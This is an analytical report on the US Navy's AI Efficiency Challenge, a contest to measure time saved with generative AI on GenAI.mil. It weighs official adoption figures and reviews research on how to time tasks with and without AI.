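# The US Navy's AI Efficiency Challenge and the Measurement of Productivity Gains from Generative AI

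## What the Navy launched and what is known about it

The AI Efficiency Challenge is a contest inside the US Department of the Navy. Sailors, Marines and civilian employees time a routine task without AI and then with an AI tool, and submit the difference with a description that colleagues can copy. The department announced the contest in a memo in March 2026. Most people outside the Navy heard of it only in the summer, after the department's chief technology officer, Justin Fanelli, gave an interview about it.

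Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to a written request, called a prompt. Most of the tools covered here are chat programs that run on large language models. These models have learned statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to compose an answer piece by piece. The answers are usually fluent but sometimes wrong.

The Department of the Navy contains two services, the Navy and the Marine Corps, along with their civilian staff. It is one of the military departments within the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War (the documents use both names). The Department of the Navy's chief information officer oversees its computer systems, and that officer's team runs the contest, according to SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Navy*, one of the two fullest public accounts of the March memo. The U.S. Navy's *Acting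 Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026), a July press release, names Barry Tanner as the person then performing the duties of chief information officer.

Two officials, Stuart Wagner and Fanelli, signed the memo. Wagner is the department's chief data and AI officer, and his office led more than a year of work on the AI strategy announced in the July release. Fanelli has made almost all of the public comments about the contest, so the claim that it is going well comes, for now, from someone who helped write the memo behind it.

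### GenAI.mil and the orders to use it

The contest depends on GenAI.mil, a platform that was three months old when the memo came out. The War Department (2025) announced it on 9 December 2025 to give military personnel, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a unit of the Pentagon's research and engineering office, led the work. The first model available was Gemini for Government, a version of Google's Gemini, and the department promised to add others and to offer free training to all its employees.

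On the same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to use it at once, according to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025). *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) reports that some Pentagon employees had seen a pop-up invitation on their screens and suspected a cybersecurity test, until posters and an email from Hegseth showed that it was real. "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day," Hegseth wrote, using the military term for a headquarters' regular cycle of meetings, reports and routines. In the passages that Arroyo and Lopez quote, he asked for daily use but set no measure of what it should achieve.

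The Navy had already been experimenting with its own AI tool, DoN GPT, which DefenseScoop (2025) reported on in June 2025. Its developers hoped it would ease the service's long-standing difficulty in adopting AI. After December, the trend was toward one shared platform. *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), an official Marine Corps message of 21 January, made GenAI.mil the Marines' standard platform and announced that an older chatbot, NIPRGPT, was being phased out. Marines could still use other approved systems for their approved purposes.

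A week later, on 28 January, the assistant secretary for research, development and acquisition, the principal military deputy and the chief information officer told every Navy and Marine Corps organisation to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April. Edwards (2026) gives the intermediate deadlines in *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI*. Commands had 15 days to report every generative AI system they ran or planned, classified or not, to a task force under the chief information officer. Within 45 days, by mid-March, the owners of those systems were to learn when to start consolidating them. The order fits the department's longer campaign to shut down redundant software, Operation Cattle Drive, which MeriTalk traces to 2020.

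Fanelli and Wagner therefore launched their contest during a mandatory move to GenAI.mil. Accounts sometimes confuse the January order with the March memo. The summer interview article attributes the direction to move to GenAI.mil to "the Navy's memo", meaning the March one. That memo may well have repeated the direction, but the deadline came from the January order, which different officials issued.

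The models available on GenAI.mil have changed since the contest began. The Pentagon announced on 9 February that it would add OpenAI's ChatGPT (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform*). CDO Magazine's *US Navy Mandates GenAI.mil for Enterprise CUI, IL5 AI Use* (2026), published in March, treats ChatGPT as already added, but *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) dates the launch to 31 August. It also reports that the department has added a government version of the chatbot Grok. Anyone who timed a task on GenAI.mil in the spring did it without ChatGPT. By October, users had more models to choose from, and probably better ones, so a difference between two entries for the same task, half a year apart, may partly reflect the change in software.

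### The March memo and the news of it

The memo, whose title begins "Accelerating AI Adoption, Free Training Resources and Measuring Time Savings", announced the challenge. It argued that the Navy was now limited by how quickly people adopted AI, no longer by what AI could do. It listed free courses for levels from basic proficiency to advanced technical skill, including a lecture series at the Naval Postgraduate School, LinkedIn Learning, Google Skills and training on Microsoft Copilot. It also explained how commands should measure the time that AI saved.

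Neither of the two detailed accounts gives the exact date of the memo. SIGNAL Media places it in "early spring", and GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Turns AI Adoption into ROI Competition*, which draws on the interview with Fanelli, dates it to March. The interview was published on Tuesday 30 June. The next day, Edwards (2026) summarised it for readers in government contracting in *Justin Fanelli on Navy’s AI Efficiency Challenge*, adding little about the contest.

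The contest had been open for about three months when the summer articles appeared, though they can give the impression that it was new. The deadline for moving to GenAI.mil had passed two months earlier. At the Sea-Air-Space conference in the spring, Fanelli had already said that the Navy had recorded hundreds of use cases for GenAI.mil, according to MeriTalk. A use case is a particular task done with AI, described well enough for others to repeat it. Fanelli did not say how many of these were contest entries or how much time any of them saved.

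### How the contest works

Sailors, Marines and the department's civilian employees are invited to enter, individually or in teams. Contractors can log in to GenAI.mil, but GovCIO Media & Research does not list them among those invited. An entry consists of time-saving data, which the organisers want "verified", and a use case that others can replicate.

The memo's method for producing the data has four steps:

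1. Measure how long a routine piece of work takes without AI. This is the baseline.
2. Measure how long the same work takes with an AI tool.
3. Check that the output is still good enough to serve its purpose.
4. Enter the figures in a central Navy portal.

Suppose a supply clerk spends 60 minutes every Friday summarizing the week's requests for parts for the head of the department. With GenAI.mil, the clerk needs 5 minutes to write the prompt and get a draft, then 20 minutes to correct it. The department head finds the result as useful as the old summaries. The clerk enters 60 minutes and 25 minutes in the portal, a saving of 35 minutes a week, and attaches the prompt so that a clerk on another base can try it.

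Fanelli and Wagner addressed these steps to commands (the Navy's term for its units and offices) as well as contestants. A command could in principle log its savings without seeking a prize. Entries presumably pass between the portal and the contest, but no public account explains how, or whether every logged saving counts as an entry.

The challenge is a contest because it ranks participants. The department planned a department-wide scoreboard with transparent metrics, and it took Marine Corps innovation challenges as its model. According to the memo, as quoted by SIGNAL Media, the department will "recognize individuals who achieve the greatest measurable time savings through AI implementation". Teams can enter, though, and a tool that five people built together could be hard to credit to one of them.

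The promise is about time, but in the interview Fanelli described the challenge more broadly, as "an ROI contest". ROI, or return on investment, is a project's benefits minus its costs, divided by its costs. The four steps collect minutes before and after but, as reported, not what the tool cost or what people did with any time saved.

Fanelli has said that rolling challenges, local competitions and hackathons will follow. At a hackathon, teams build a working tool in a day or a few days. Some of these efforts aim to do more than save time on a task. Fanelli told SIGNAL Media about one data challenge where participants tried to turn inefficient manual processes into automated forecasts, before a panel of senior leaders. He also spoke to GovCIO Media & Research about getting rid of "whole swaths of work that are low value". Comparing task times works for the clerk's summary but less well for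 a process the Navy abolishes, because there is no second time to measure.

The public record names one early participant, Joyce Silkworth-Mallory, a senior chief (a senior enlisted rank) who works as an aviation electronics technician. By Fanelli's account, she found several ways to save time in her helicopter squadron during the first week of the challenge. Fanelli praised her because "she brought the numbers to prove it", but the article omits those numbers, along with which tasks she sped up, which AI tool she used, how she took her baseline and who checked the result. Her case is good evidence that somebody entered promptly and measured something, but outsiders cannot tell from it how much time she saved.

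### Work that the data rules exclude

GenAI.mil is accredited at Impact Level 5, which allows it to handle controlled unclassified information. This is material that is not secret but that the government must still protect, such as many technical and procurement documents. The January order prohibits putting personally identifiable information or protected health information on the platform, and the Marine Corps message also prohibits classified information.

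No one has published a list of the tasks that this excludes from the contest, but the rules allow a fair guess. A Navy clinic could not use the platform to summarise patients' notes or draft referrals from their records. Much personnel work would also be excluded, because performance evaluations, pay disputes and award nominations concern named people and usually contain many identifying details. So would planning that uses classified material. Entrants could still use the platform for work such as maintenance schedules, contract paperwork, training material, technical manuals and general correspondence, so long as they leave out personal details.

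These exclusions are awkward for a contest about paperwork, since clinics and personnel offices produce so much of it. A personnel clerk could remove the names by hand, use the AI, and put the names back, but an honest entry would have to count the time this takes. An evaluation without a name may still identify its subject if only one person on the ship holds that job.

The contest's rules may differ from the platform's. The Marine Corps message lets Marines keep using other approved systems, such as CamoGPT, and the memo's list of courses includes Microsoft's Copilot. It is unknown whether the organisers accept savings made with these tools. If they do, which work is eligible depends on what each tool is approved for.

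Access probably also affects who enters. GenAI.mil requires a government identity card and a connection to the department's unclassified network. According to *Navy CTO*, a later GovCIO Media & Research interview with Fanelli, the Navy planned to begin deploying generative AI aboard ships by the first quarter of fiscal 2027 (October to December 2026). Crews at sea may therefore have had fewer chances to compete than staff ashore during the contest's first months.

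The Marine Corps message warns that the tools can give inaccurate, biased or incomplete answers, and it makes each user responsible for verifying the output before official use. If a Marine's entry leaves this checking out of the time "with AI", it describes a way of working that the Marine Corps does not permit.

### What the Navy has not made public

The full text of the March memo does not seem to be public. Outsiders know it from passages quoted by GovCIO Media & Research and SIGNAL Media, and from Fanelli's remarks. As of early December 2026, there were no published contest rules, which would cover matters such as closing dates, categories, the minimum number of timings for a baseline, and how to compare a two-hour saving on a yearly report with a two-minute saving on a daily log. The department has not described any prize beyond the word "recognize".

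The most important unknown is what "verified" means. None of the four steps, as reported, requires a second person to confirm the times. The organisers may confirm them when they receive an entry, a commanding officer may sign for it, or "verified" may mean only that the entrant measured the times instead of guessing.

The Navy has also published no scoreboard, list of winners or total of hours saved. The Pentagon has been more willing to release user counts. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, reported about half a million "power users" by September. In the later interview, which followed the July strategy, Fanelli said that the Navy was running "structured challenges" and comparing cost and duration with earlier baselines. He mentioned a growing "stack of wins" but gave no figures from the contest. Konkel and Robles (2026),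 in *Navy’s tech playbook serves as ‘toolkit’ for rest of government*, reported in October that the Navy was sharing with others what it had learned from its technology pilots and from closing old systems.

Three smaller stories have no stated connection with the challenge, though they could easily be mistaken for its results. SIGNAL Media's article on the memo describes two of them. Lieutenant Jonathan Shepherd built a tool in under six weeks to rank a ship's maintenance jobs by urgency, and Shaele Baker, a resource specialist at a naval weapons centre, automated the approval of purchase-card orders. Baker wrote that her small team could work "as if we were 30% larger". This is the closest thing to a productivity figure in the coverage of the memo, but it is her own estimate and has no published baseline. The third story comes from NAVAIR (2026), the command that buys and supports naval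 aircraft, which held a "promptathon" where one team built an AI agent to draft the cost and schedule review requirements in contract documents.

The clearest example of a finished contest is the submarine fleet's own Project Silent Edge AI Challenge. Submarine Force Atlantic (2026) honoured five winners on 26 August, with separate categories for junior enlisted sailors, senior enlisted sailors and officers, afloat and ashore. Each received a letter of commendation on behalf of the force's commander. One winner built a workflow that checks a reactor's maintenance schedule against the actual state of the plant, and another built one that forecasts underwater noise from naval weather messages. The announcement does not mention the department-wide challenge. Only one of its five project descriptions gives times before and after, for Lieutenant Matthew Dwyer's tool for auditing instructors' qualifications,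 which cut a "multi-hour" manual review to "minutes".

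## Adoption speed as the Navy's stated problem

Wagner and Fanelli justified the challenge by arguing that learning and adapting faster than its competitors is a "national security imperative" for the Navy. "The bottleneck is no longer capability — it is adoption speed," they wrote in the March memo, quoted by GovCIO Media & Research.

Adoption means how many people use AI tools, how often, and for how much of their work. It is easily confused with access, which requires only an account. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that the Pentagon had added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil. The 3 million figure counts everyone who can use the tools, including anyone who never opens them. People who do send prompts benefit only if their work improves. A yeoman (a Navy clerk) could send thirty prompts a day and spend longer repairing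 the drafts than writing them from scratch would have taken. The Pentagon publishes figures for access and use, but almost none for benefit.

Spelled out, the memo's argument needs four premises:

1. AI tools are already good enough for much of the Navy's work.
2. Too few people use them, or people use them too little.
3. More use produces more capability.
4. Rivals are adopting AI too, so delay costs security.

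If all four hold, a contest that speeds up adoption serves national security.

### Where the tools are good enough

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that the Pentagon should deploy AI tools widely and stop treating them as a subject for more research. According to the article, AI can help produce contracts in hours instead of weeks and already predicts maintenance problems on some Air Force platforms.

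Government staff also get new models sooner than they used to. Jonathan Hudgins, a manager at Google Public Sector, says in AFCEA's *GenAI.mil* that Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the platform on the day of its public release. The article is sponsored content about Google's product, but its claim about the release date is easy to check.

In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, says he told a short-handed team to use GenAI.mil for a report it owed to Congress. About a week later, the team told him the report was its best in five years. The team was judging its own work, and Glassman did not identify the report, so nobody else can compare it with the earlier ones.

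*Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) records a more mixed account from officials in two other services in November 2026. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said that AI had "really earned its place" in automated target recognition, where software picks out objects of military interest in images and other sensor data, and had taken a large burden off human analysts. But he said that vendors and enthusiasts had repeatedly overpromised on automated intelligence analysis, which "doesn't exist today". In his view, AI helps analysts search their material faster but cannot replace their judgement.

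Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, said AI was most useful for taking people off low-value activities and had helped in human resources and logistics. He blamed the hype on people who expect AI to replace staff when it can only assist them. Neither official gave figures, and neither works for the Navy.

Their account supports the first premise for routine office work, which is what the challenge is about, but counts against any broader version of that premise. Damchik's success story also supports GenAI.mil less than it may seem to, because recognising targets is a specialised job, very different from writing a supply clerk's weekly summary.

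The memo's wording also leaves out computing power, another possible bottleneck besides capability and adoption. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying in September that "we don't have the capacity". Stanley wants the department to choose models of the right size for each job, so that answering prompts costs less. The Pentagon has asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them. A contest that persuades many more people to use AI would increase the demand for computing power.

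Training may also be scarce. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for courses on the technology and others were on a waiting list, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*.

### How many people use GenAI.mil, and how often

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made the boldest claim about use in June 2026, when he said that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI "every day", compared with 80,000 AI users in December. DefenseScoop quoted him but left "every day" out of its headline. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) presented the number as daily users of GenAI.mil. If Michael was right, the second premise is doubtful, because more than two-fifths of the workforce was using AI daily only three months after Wagner and Fanelli named adoption as the bottleneck.

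His starting figure is uncertain too. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave the same number of generative AI users, 80,000, for January 2025, when the second Trump administration took office. Harper reported that these people used tools the military had built for itself. If Mazol's date is right, the rise to 1.5 million took about seventeen months instead of six. Either way, the 80,000 were using earlier tools, since GenAI.mil opened only in December 2025.

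Most other official counts are of "unique users", which normally means everyone who has used a service at least once. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* put the total above one million two months after launch, and a Pentagon official had already given 1.1 million in early February, according to PubKGroup's *Five Out of Six Military Branches Have Elevated GenAI.mil*. Glassman gave 1.2 million in April. On 26 June the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, or CDAO (2026), wrote that over 1.6 million people "have used" the platform, and a week later Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported almost 1.7 million. These totals cannot fall, because they still include people who tried the chatbot once and stopped using it.

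Prompt counts are a better test of daily use. Hegseth said in June that GenAI.mil had attracted more than 1.3 million unique users and 77 million prompts, according to AFCEA. That is about 59 prompts per user over roughly six months, or one every three days. People usually send a chatbot several prompts at a sitting, so most users cannot have used it daily throughout the period.

Late joiners lower the average, but they explain only part of the gap. About 1.1 million of the 1.3 million users had joined by early February. Even if those users had sent every prompt, and none before February, they would have averaged 70 each over about four months, or less than one per working day.

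A better defence of Michael is that use was rising quickly. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) gave a total of 57 million prompts on 22 May, so some 20 million more were sent before Hegseth spoke. If Hegseth spoke at the very start of June, people were sending up to two million prompts a day, just enough for 1.5 million people to send one each. If he spoke at the end of June, the rate was about half a million a day, too few to support Michael's claim. Michael may also have been counting other AI tools, since he said "AI" and not "GenAI.mil".

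Mazol's figures from September are easier to believe. He said that 1.7 million of the department's three million people, all of whom could log in, had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million seemed to use it "pretty much every day". He did not explain how the department identifies a daily user, but half a million is a third of the number Michael had given three months earlier.

*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the same week, reports that a top Pentagon official gave a one-week user count higher than Mazol's total since the platform's launch. Mazol's total may have been out of date, since it matches the count from early July, and the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August gave people a reason to log in. The weekly figure could also be a count of visits. Outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy without published definitions.

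By Mazol's figures, most people with access to GenAI.mil rarely or never use it. No official has published an estimate of how many of them have work it could help with, so it is unclear whether that is too little use. Glassman doubted that adoption would ever reach 100%, because the department employs many mechanics and others who do not sit at a computer. He called user numbers "an interesting indicator" and said he cared more about the efficiencies.

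Low use also has several possible causes, and a contest can address only some of them. According to Fortune (2026), the Brookings Institution studied federal agencies through the end of 2025 and attributed slow adoption to stretched staff, a risk-averse culture, trouble with procurement and funding, and low public trust in AI. Public recognition from senior officials might well reassure a petty officer who fears getting into trouble for using a chatbot, but it does not help a crew without a network connection or a clinic that is not allowed to put its records on the platform.

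The only public evidence on adoption within the Navy is a claim by Fanelli, who told GovCIO Media & Research that the Department of the Navy led the Pentagon in use of GenAI.mil per person and that he wanted more people to use it. He did not say whether he was counting people who had logged in, regular users or prompts. The Pentagon has not published comparable per-person figures for each service, which would be needed to check the claim. It is plausible, because the Navy had ordered its commands to move to the platform by 30 April. If it is true, slow adoption is a smaller problem in the Navy than in any other service.

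### From more use to more capability

Fanelli bases his case for the third premise on learning by doing. He told SIGNAL Media that people who use AI regularly will "almost definitely" save some time and may discover new opportunities. He wants them to record the time they save, add it up, and reinvest it in something useful. The gains multiply when others copy a good idea. Michael described a similar process for the whole Pentagon, in which staff study what people use GenAI.mil for and spread the results.

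Hudgins, who is also a lieutenant colonel in the Air Force Reserve, estimates in AFCEA's sponsored article that administrative tasks take two to three hours of a service member's day. If he is right, there is a lot of time to save, and an hour saved on paperwork could go to repairing aircraft or training. But this requires a task that suits the tool, a saving that remains after the output is checked, and a supervisor who does not fill the free hour with more paperwork. Counting users or prompts cannot show whether any of these conditions is met.

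More use of AI may even reduce output in the short run. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton business school, advises organisations to budget for inefficiency while staff learn what to hand over to the tools. It describes these shocks as temporary, so they are a reason for patience and do not refute the premise that more use raises output in the long run. They can still affect contest results, because an entrant who times a task in the first week of using AI may record a loss on work that would show a gain by the third month.

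Damchik's experience is a harder problem for the premise. If automated analysis does not yet work, an intelligence office will gain no capability by adopting it faster or using it more. Greater use helps only on tasks the tool can do well enough, so whether the third premise holds for a given task depends on whether the first does.

Glassman warned that there may never be "cold, hard metrics" for all of the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with PCs and Microsoft Word. The challenge partly answers him by asking for minutes before and after, which measures benefit, although Wagner and Fanelli justified it in terms of adoption. Fanelli has since put more emphasis on outcomes, telling GovCIO Media & Research that the Navy's new AI strategy was guidance to "stop focusing on the activity only" and to connect everything to an outcome.

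### Rivals and the cost of delay

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the fourth premise some independent support. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, states that adversaries and competitors are investing heavily in AI in ways that threaten global security. In June, Michael said that the United States had better chips, researchers and models than China, while China had plentiful electricity, "a lot of will" and no local opposition to data centres. Graham reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer, asked to slow down, replied in September that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

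This evidence covers investment, computing power and the pace of AI development. It doesn't show how quickly Chinese naval staff are adopting chatbots for paperwork, so the US Navy could be ahead or behind in using AI for routine tasks. The premise is strongest where AI affects combat directly, as in target recognition. It is weaker for summarizing parts requests, where a month's delay would waste some staff hours but probably do little harm to security.

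Even if all four premises hold, the contest still has to speed up adoption. Fanelli said the Navy had "found the mavericks who were leaning farthest forward" and wanted to share their work with everyone else. Such people would probably use AI without a contest, so the contest's effect on adoption depends on how many colleagues copy them. The Pentagon-wide total rose from 1.1 million in February to almost 1.7 million in July, but during those months the Navy was also under orders to move to the platform, and new features were arriving. Monthly figures for Navy users from before and after March would help separate these causes, but the Navy has not released any.

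### The understaffed office for responsible AI

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, part of the CDAO, is meant to make fast adoption safe, but it is short of staff. Responsible AI is the department's effort to ensure that its AI systems are trustworthy. According to GAO, the department's 2022 plan presents this effort as a way to speed adoption, because people hesitate less to use systems they trust. The division was to build that trust by testing and monitoring systems, and to remove policy barriers.

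The office had filled only three of its ten authorised positions in February 2026, a month before the Navy's memo, according to Oliverio's article on the GAO findings, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The ten were to include an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the audit, *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Air Force officials told the auditors that they had struggled to learn from other parts of the department while setting up their own oversight. By April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete.

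GAO also surveyed ten military organisations, including the Navy and the Marine Corps, about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that four respondents said no requirements for their project matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and that three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their project's output. The ten projects cannot represent the 378 that the department had recorded, and GAO does not generalise from them. Some of the ten, such as automatic target recognition, carry much higher stakes than anything a clerk would enter in the challenge.

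How much these findings count against the memo depends on the kind of adoption. Well over a million people started using GenAI.mil while most of the division's positions were vacant, so the shortage did not visibly limit use. Michael regards the platform as an ordinary office tool, subject to the same rules as a web browser. That is reasonable for a single letter or summary, which the sender can read and correct.

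That argument is less convincing for a contest that asks people to copy one another's methods. Suppose a winning prompt for summarising maintenance records regularly omits one type of fault. Each of a hundred squadrons that adopt it might miss an error or two without being concerned, and only someone who compared results across squadrons would notice the pattern. The Navy could assign its own staff to make that comparison, and perhaps it has. MeriTalk reported that Navy and Marine Corps leaders at a conference in San Diego early in the year described adoption as a balance of risk and reward.

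GAO recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the division's staffing needs, and the Pentagon agreed with both recommendations. CDAO officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was restructuring.

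## Measuring the time a task takes with and without AI

The contest's first two steps come down to a subtraction: the baseline minus the time with AI. The entrant should measure the baseline before the comparison starts, and the time with AI should contain every minute that a person spends on the task. The difference is then the net time saved:

Net time saved = baseline − (loading documents + prompting + waiting + checking + correcting)

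Time spent waiting for the model counts only when the person can do nothing else, so it doesn't count if a clerk answers email while the model writes. Abandoned attempts count in full. If the draft is useless and the clerk writes the document without AI, the time with AI is the time spent prompting plus the whole unaided time. Both timings also have to start and stop at the same points. If the unaided timing runs until the proofread document is sent, the AI timing can't end when the draft appears.

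Some costs come only once, such as learning the tool, writing a prompt that works and testing it on old records. They belong to no single week, so the entrant subtracts them from the running total:

Saving over a period = (net time saved × number of repetitions) − set-up time

In an invented example, a petty officer in a ship's engineering department writes a weekly maintenance summary, which takes 240 minutes unaided. With AI it takes 30 minutes of prompting (including loading the records and waiting for drafts) and 60 minutes of checking and editing. That saves 150 minutes a week, or 115 hours over 46 working weeks. Set-up takes 10 hours, so the first four weeks of savings only offset that time, and the first-year saving is 105 hours.

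| What the petty officer counts | Weekly saving | First-year claim |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 210 minutes | 161 hours |
| Prompting, checking and editing | 150 minutes | 115 hours |
| The same, and set-up | 150 minutes | 105 hours |

Stopping the clock when the AI produces a draft raises the claimed time saving by more than half, and nothing in the entry would look odd. Small timing errors also grow when entrants "extrapolate" a weekly saving, as Fanelli suggested to SIGNAL Media. An error of ten minutes a week becomes almost eight hours over 46 weeks.

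When people use AI for a task, generating the reply usually takes the least time. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *The efficiency-gain illusion* that people using a chatbot for short tasks spent 48.7 seconds prompting and 37.6 seconds reading and using the answer. In their companion paper, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), the model took under three seconds on average to reply.

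Studies of AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's notes, show that the measured time saving depends heavily on which part of a job is timed. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation study in primary care, scribes cut the time spent on notes by 69.1%, but appointments were not significantly shorter. *Ambient scribe in general practice* reports a similar pattern in real consultations, where documentation took 42.7 seconds less per consultation but the total length did not change. The doctors may have spent the saved time on their patients.

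A larger American study by Rotenstein and colleagues, summarised in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes with several thousand who did not. The adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the records system as a whole. The margins of error overlap, so the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. If it is real, the adopters spent some of the saved time on other tasks in the records system.

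### Where the baseline comes from

Asking people to remember how long a task took is the easiest way to get a baseline, but it is risky. *Four minutes for a patient, twenty seconds for a relative* compared physicians' estimates of their working days with observers' timings at a university hospital. The physicians estimated that they spent 226 minutes a day on documentation, while the observers measured 148. Yet the physicians estimated their total working hours almost exactly, so they seem to have misjudged how their time was divided. If the petty officer overestimated in the same proportion, the true baseline of 240 minutes would be remembered as 366, and the claimed saving would be 276 minutes instead of 150.

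Estimates from memory are more accurate for short, self-contained tasks. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* expected tasks of a minute or two to take 99 seconds on average without AI, and a separate group that did them unaided took 93.7 seconds. A summary that takes four hours, written between interruptions, is probably more like the physicians' paperwork than like these short tasks.

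Memory of working without AI may also drift once people have used AI for a while. In *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), system administrators described getting used to AI's speed and feeling slow when they worked by hand, while the effort of prompting and checking went unnoticed. These are impressions, not timings, so they don't show how large the effect is. But Hegseth had told the whole department to use AI daily three months before the contest opened, so some entrants will have had to reconstruct a way of working they had already given up.

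Large surveys have the same weakness. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) estimated that Microsoft's Copilot assistant saved its users 19 minutes a day. It compared 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence, an improvement on an earlier cross-government estimate of 26 minutes, which had no comparison group. But the department took no measurements before the trial, staff reported their own times, and the users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues.

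Timing a task as it happens avoids the problem of recall, especially if someone else does the timing. *Ambient scribe in general practice* calls continuous outside observation the gold standard for timing. Observed times can differ sharply from self-reports. In *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), staff at Britain's Department for Business and Trade kept diaries for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and estimating how long it would have taken without. For data analysis, they reported an average saving of two hours a task. But when evaluators watched people do an assigned analysis in Excel, those with Copilot took 25 minutes and those without took under 21.

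The diaries and the observed sessions agreed better on summarising than on data analysis. The diaries recorded a saving of 1.6 hours per research summary, and in the observed sessions people summarised reports in under 13 minutes with Copilot and almost 42 without. Emails took almost the same time with or without it. These times are rough, because only six people did the observed tasks with Copilot and five without, and the tasks had to fit into an hour. But on data analysis the two methods differed on whether Copilot saved time at all, and a scoreboard based on diaries would have recorded a gain where the observed sessions showed a loss.

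Computer logs are a third source. Existing logs take little effort to use and don't depend on memory, but they record only what happens inside one system. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, physicians reported much longer documentation times than their note-editing logs recorded. Part of the gap was probably faulty recall, and part was real work that the log left out, such as writing prescriptions and referrals. *The Influence of Electronic Health Record Use on Physician Burnout* describes a gap of more than five hours between physicians' perceived after-hours work and the logged time, which may have left out email and logging in. The true time in such cases probably lies between the two figures. A log of the petty officer's chatbot sessions would record the 30 minutes of prompting but could miss most of the 60 minutes of editing if that happened in a word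 processor.

Logs of AI use don't show how long a task would have taken without AI, so researchers have to estimate it. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, used an AI model to do this. From 5,305 transcripts of seven of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, a programming agent, the model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same output. These estimates implied speed-ups of 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person, which METR treats as a soft upper bound. The model's time estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human estimates and were mostly too long, partly because staff are quicker at their own speciality than a generic engineer. Because such estimates could be off by a factor of two, they are of little use for claims about minutes saved.

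The petty officer's best choice is to record the task's start and finish times for several ordinary weeks before using the AI tool.

### Errors that survive a good stopwatch

Even exact timings can mislead. Suppose the petty officer takes the baseline in a week when an inspection has doubled the number of faults to report, and the summary takes 330 minutes. The next week is normal, and the summary takes 90 minutes with AI. The claimed saving is 240 minutes a week, or 184 hours over 46 weeks before subtracting set-up time, but 69 of those hours come from the unusually busy baseline week rather than the AI tool. This can happen without any cheating, because people tend to start looking for help just after a bad week, and bad weeks are usually followed by better ones.

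Timing the task over several weeks, chosen in advance, removes most of the error. Adjusting for the amount of work in each week also helps. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a raw difference of 81 seconds per patient between notes written without and with a scribe. Adjusting for the patients' condition and other features of the visit reduced the difference to 72.6 seconds. The petty officer could record the number of faults in each summary to make a similar adjustment.

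Timing a task for several weeks before and after AI is introduced doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because other things can change in between. One study covered by *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* followed 3,442 physicians. Time on notes per patient fell by 0.5 minutes (from 5.3 to 4.8) among those who used scribes and by 0.3 minutes (from 5.0 to 4.7) among those who didn't. Only the 0.2-minute difference can plausibly be credited to the software. A command that introduced a shorter summary format in the same month as GenAI.mil would need a similar comparison, with a section that got the new format but not the AI.

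Doing the same task twice creates a different problem. If the petty officer writes this week's summary by hand and then again with AI, the second run is faster partly because the petty officer already knows which pumps are out of service. Checking the draft might take 30 minutes instead of 60, giving a saving of 180 minutes, which is more than later weeks would show. If the AI run comes first, the unaided run benefits instead, and the measured saving is too small. Yu and colleagues used separate groups of people for the two conditions because familiarity with a task would have distorted the times. Differences in skill roughly average out across 836 people but not across an office of three, so it is better there for one person to alternate, doing one week's records by hand and the next week's with AI.

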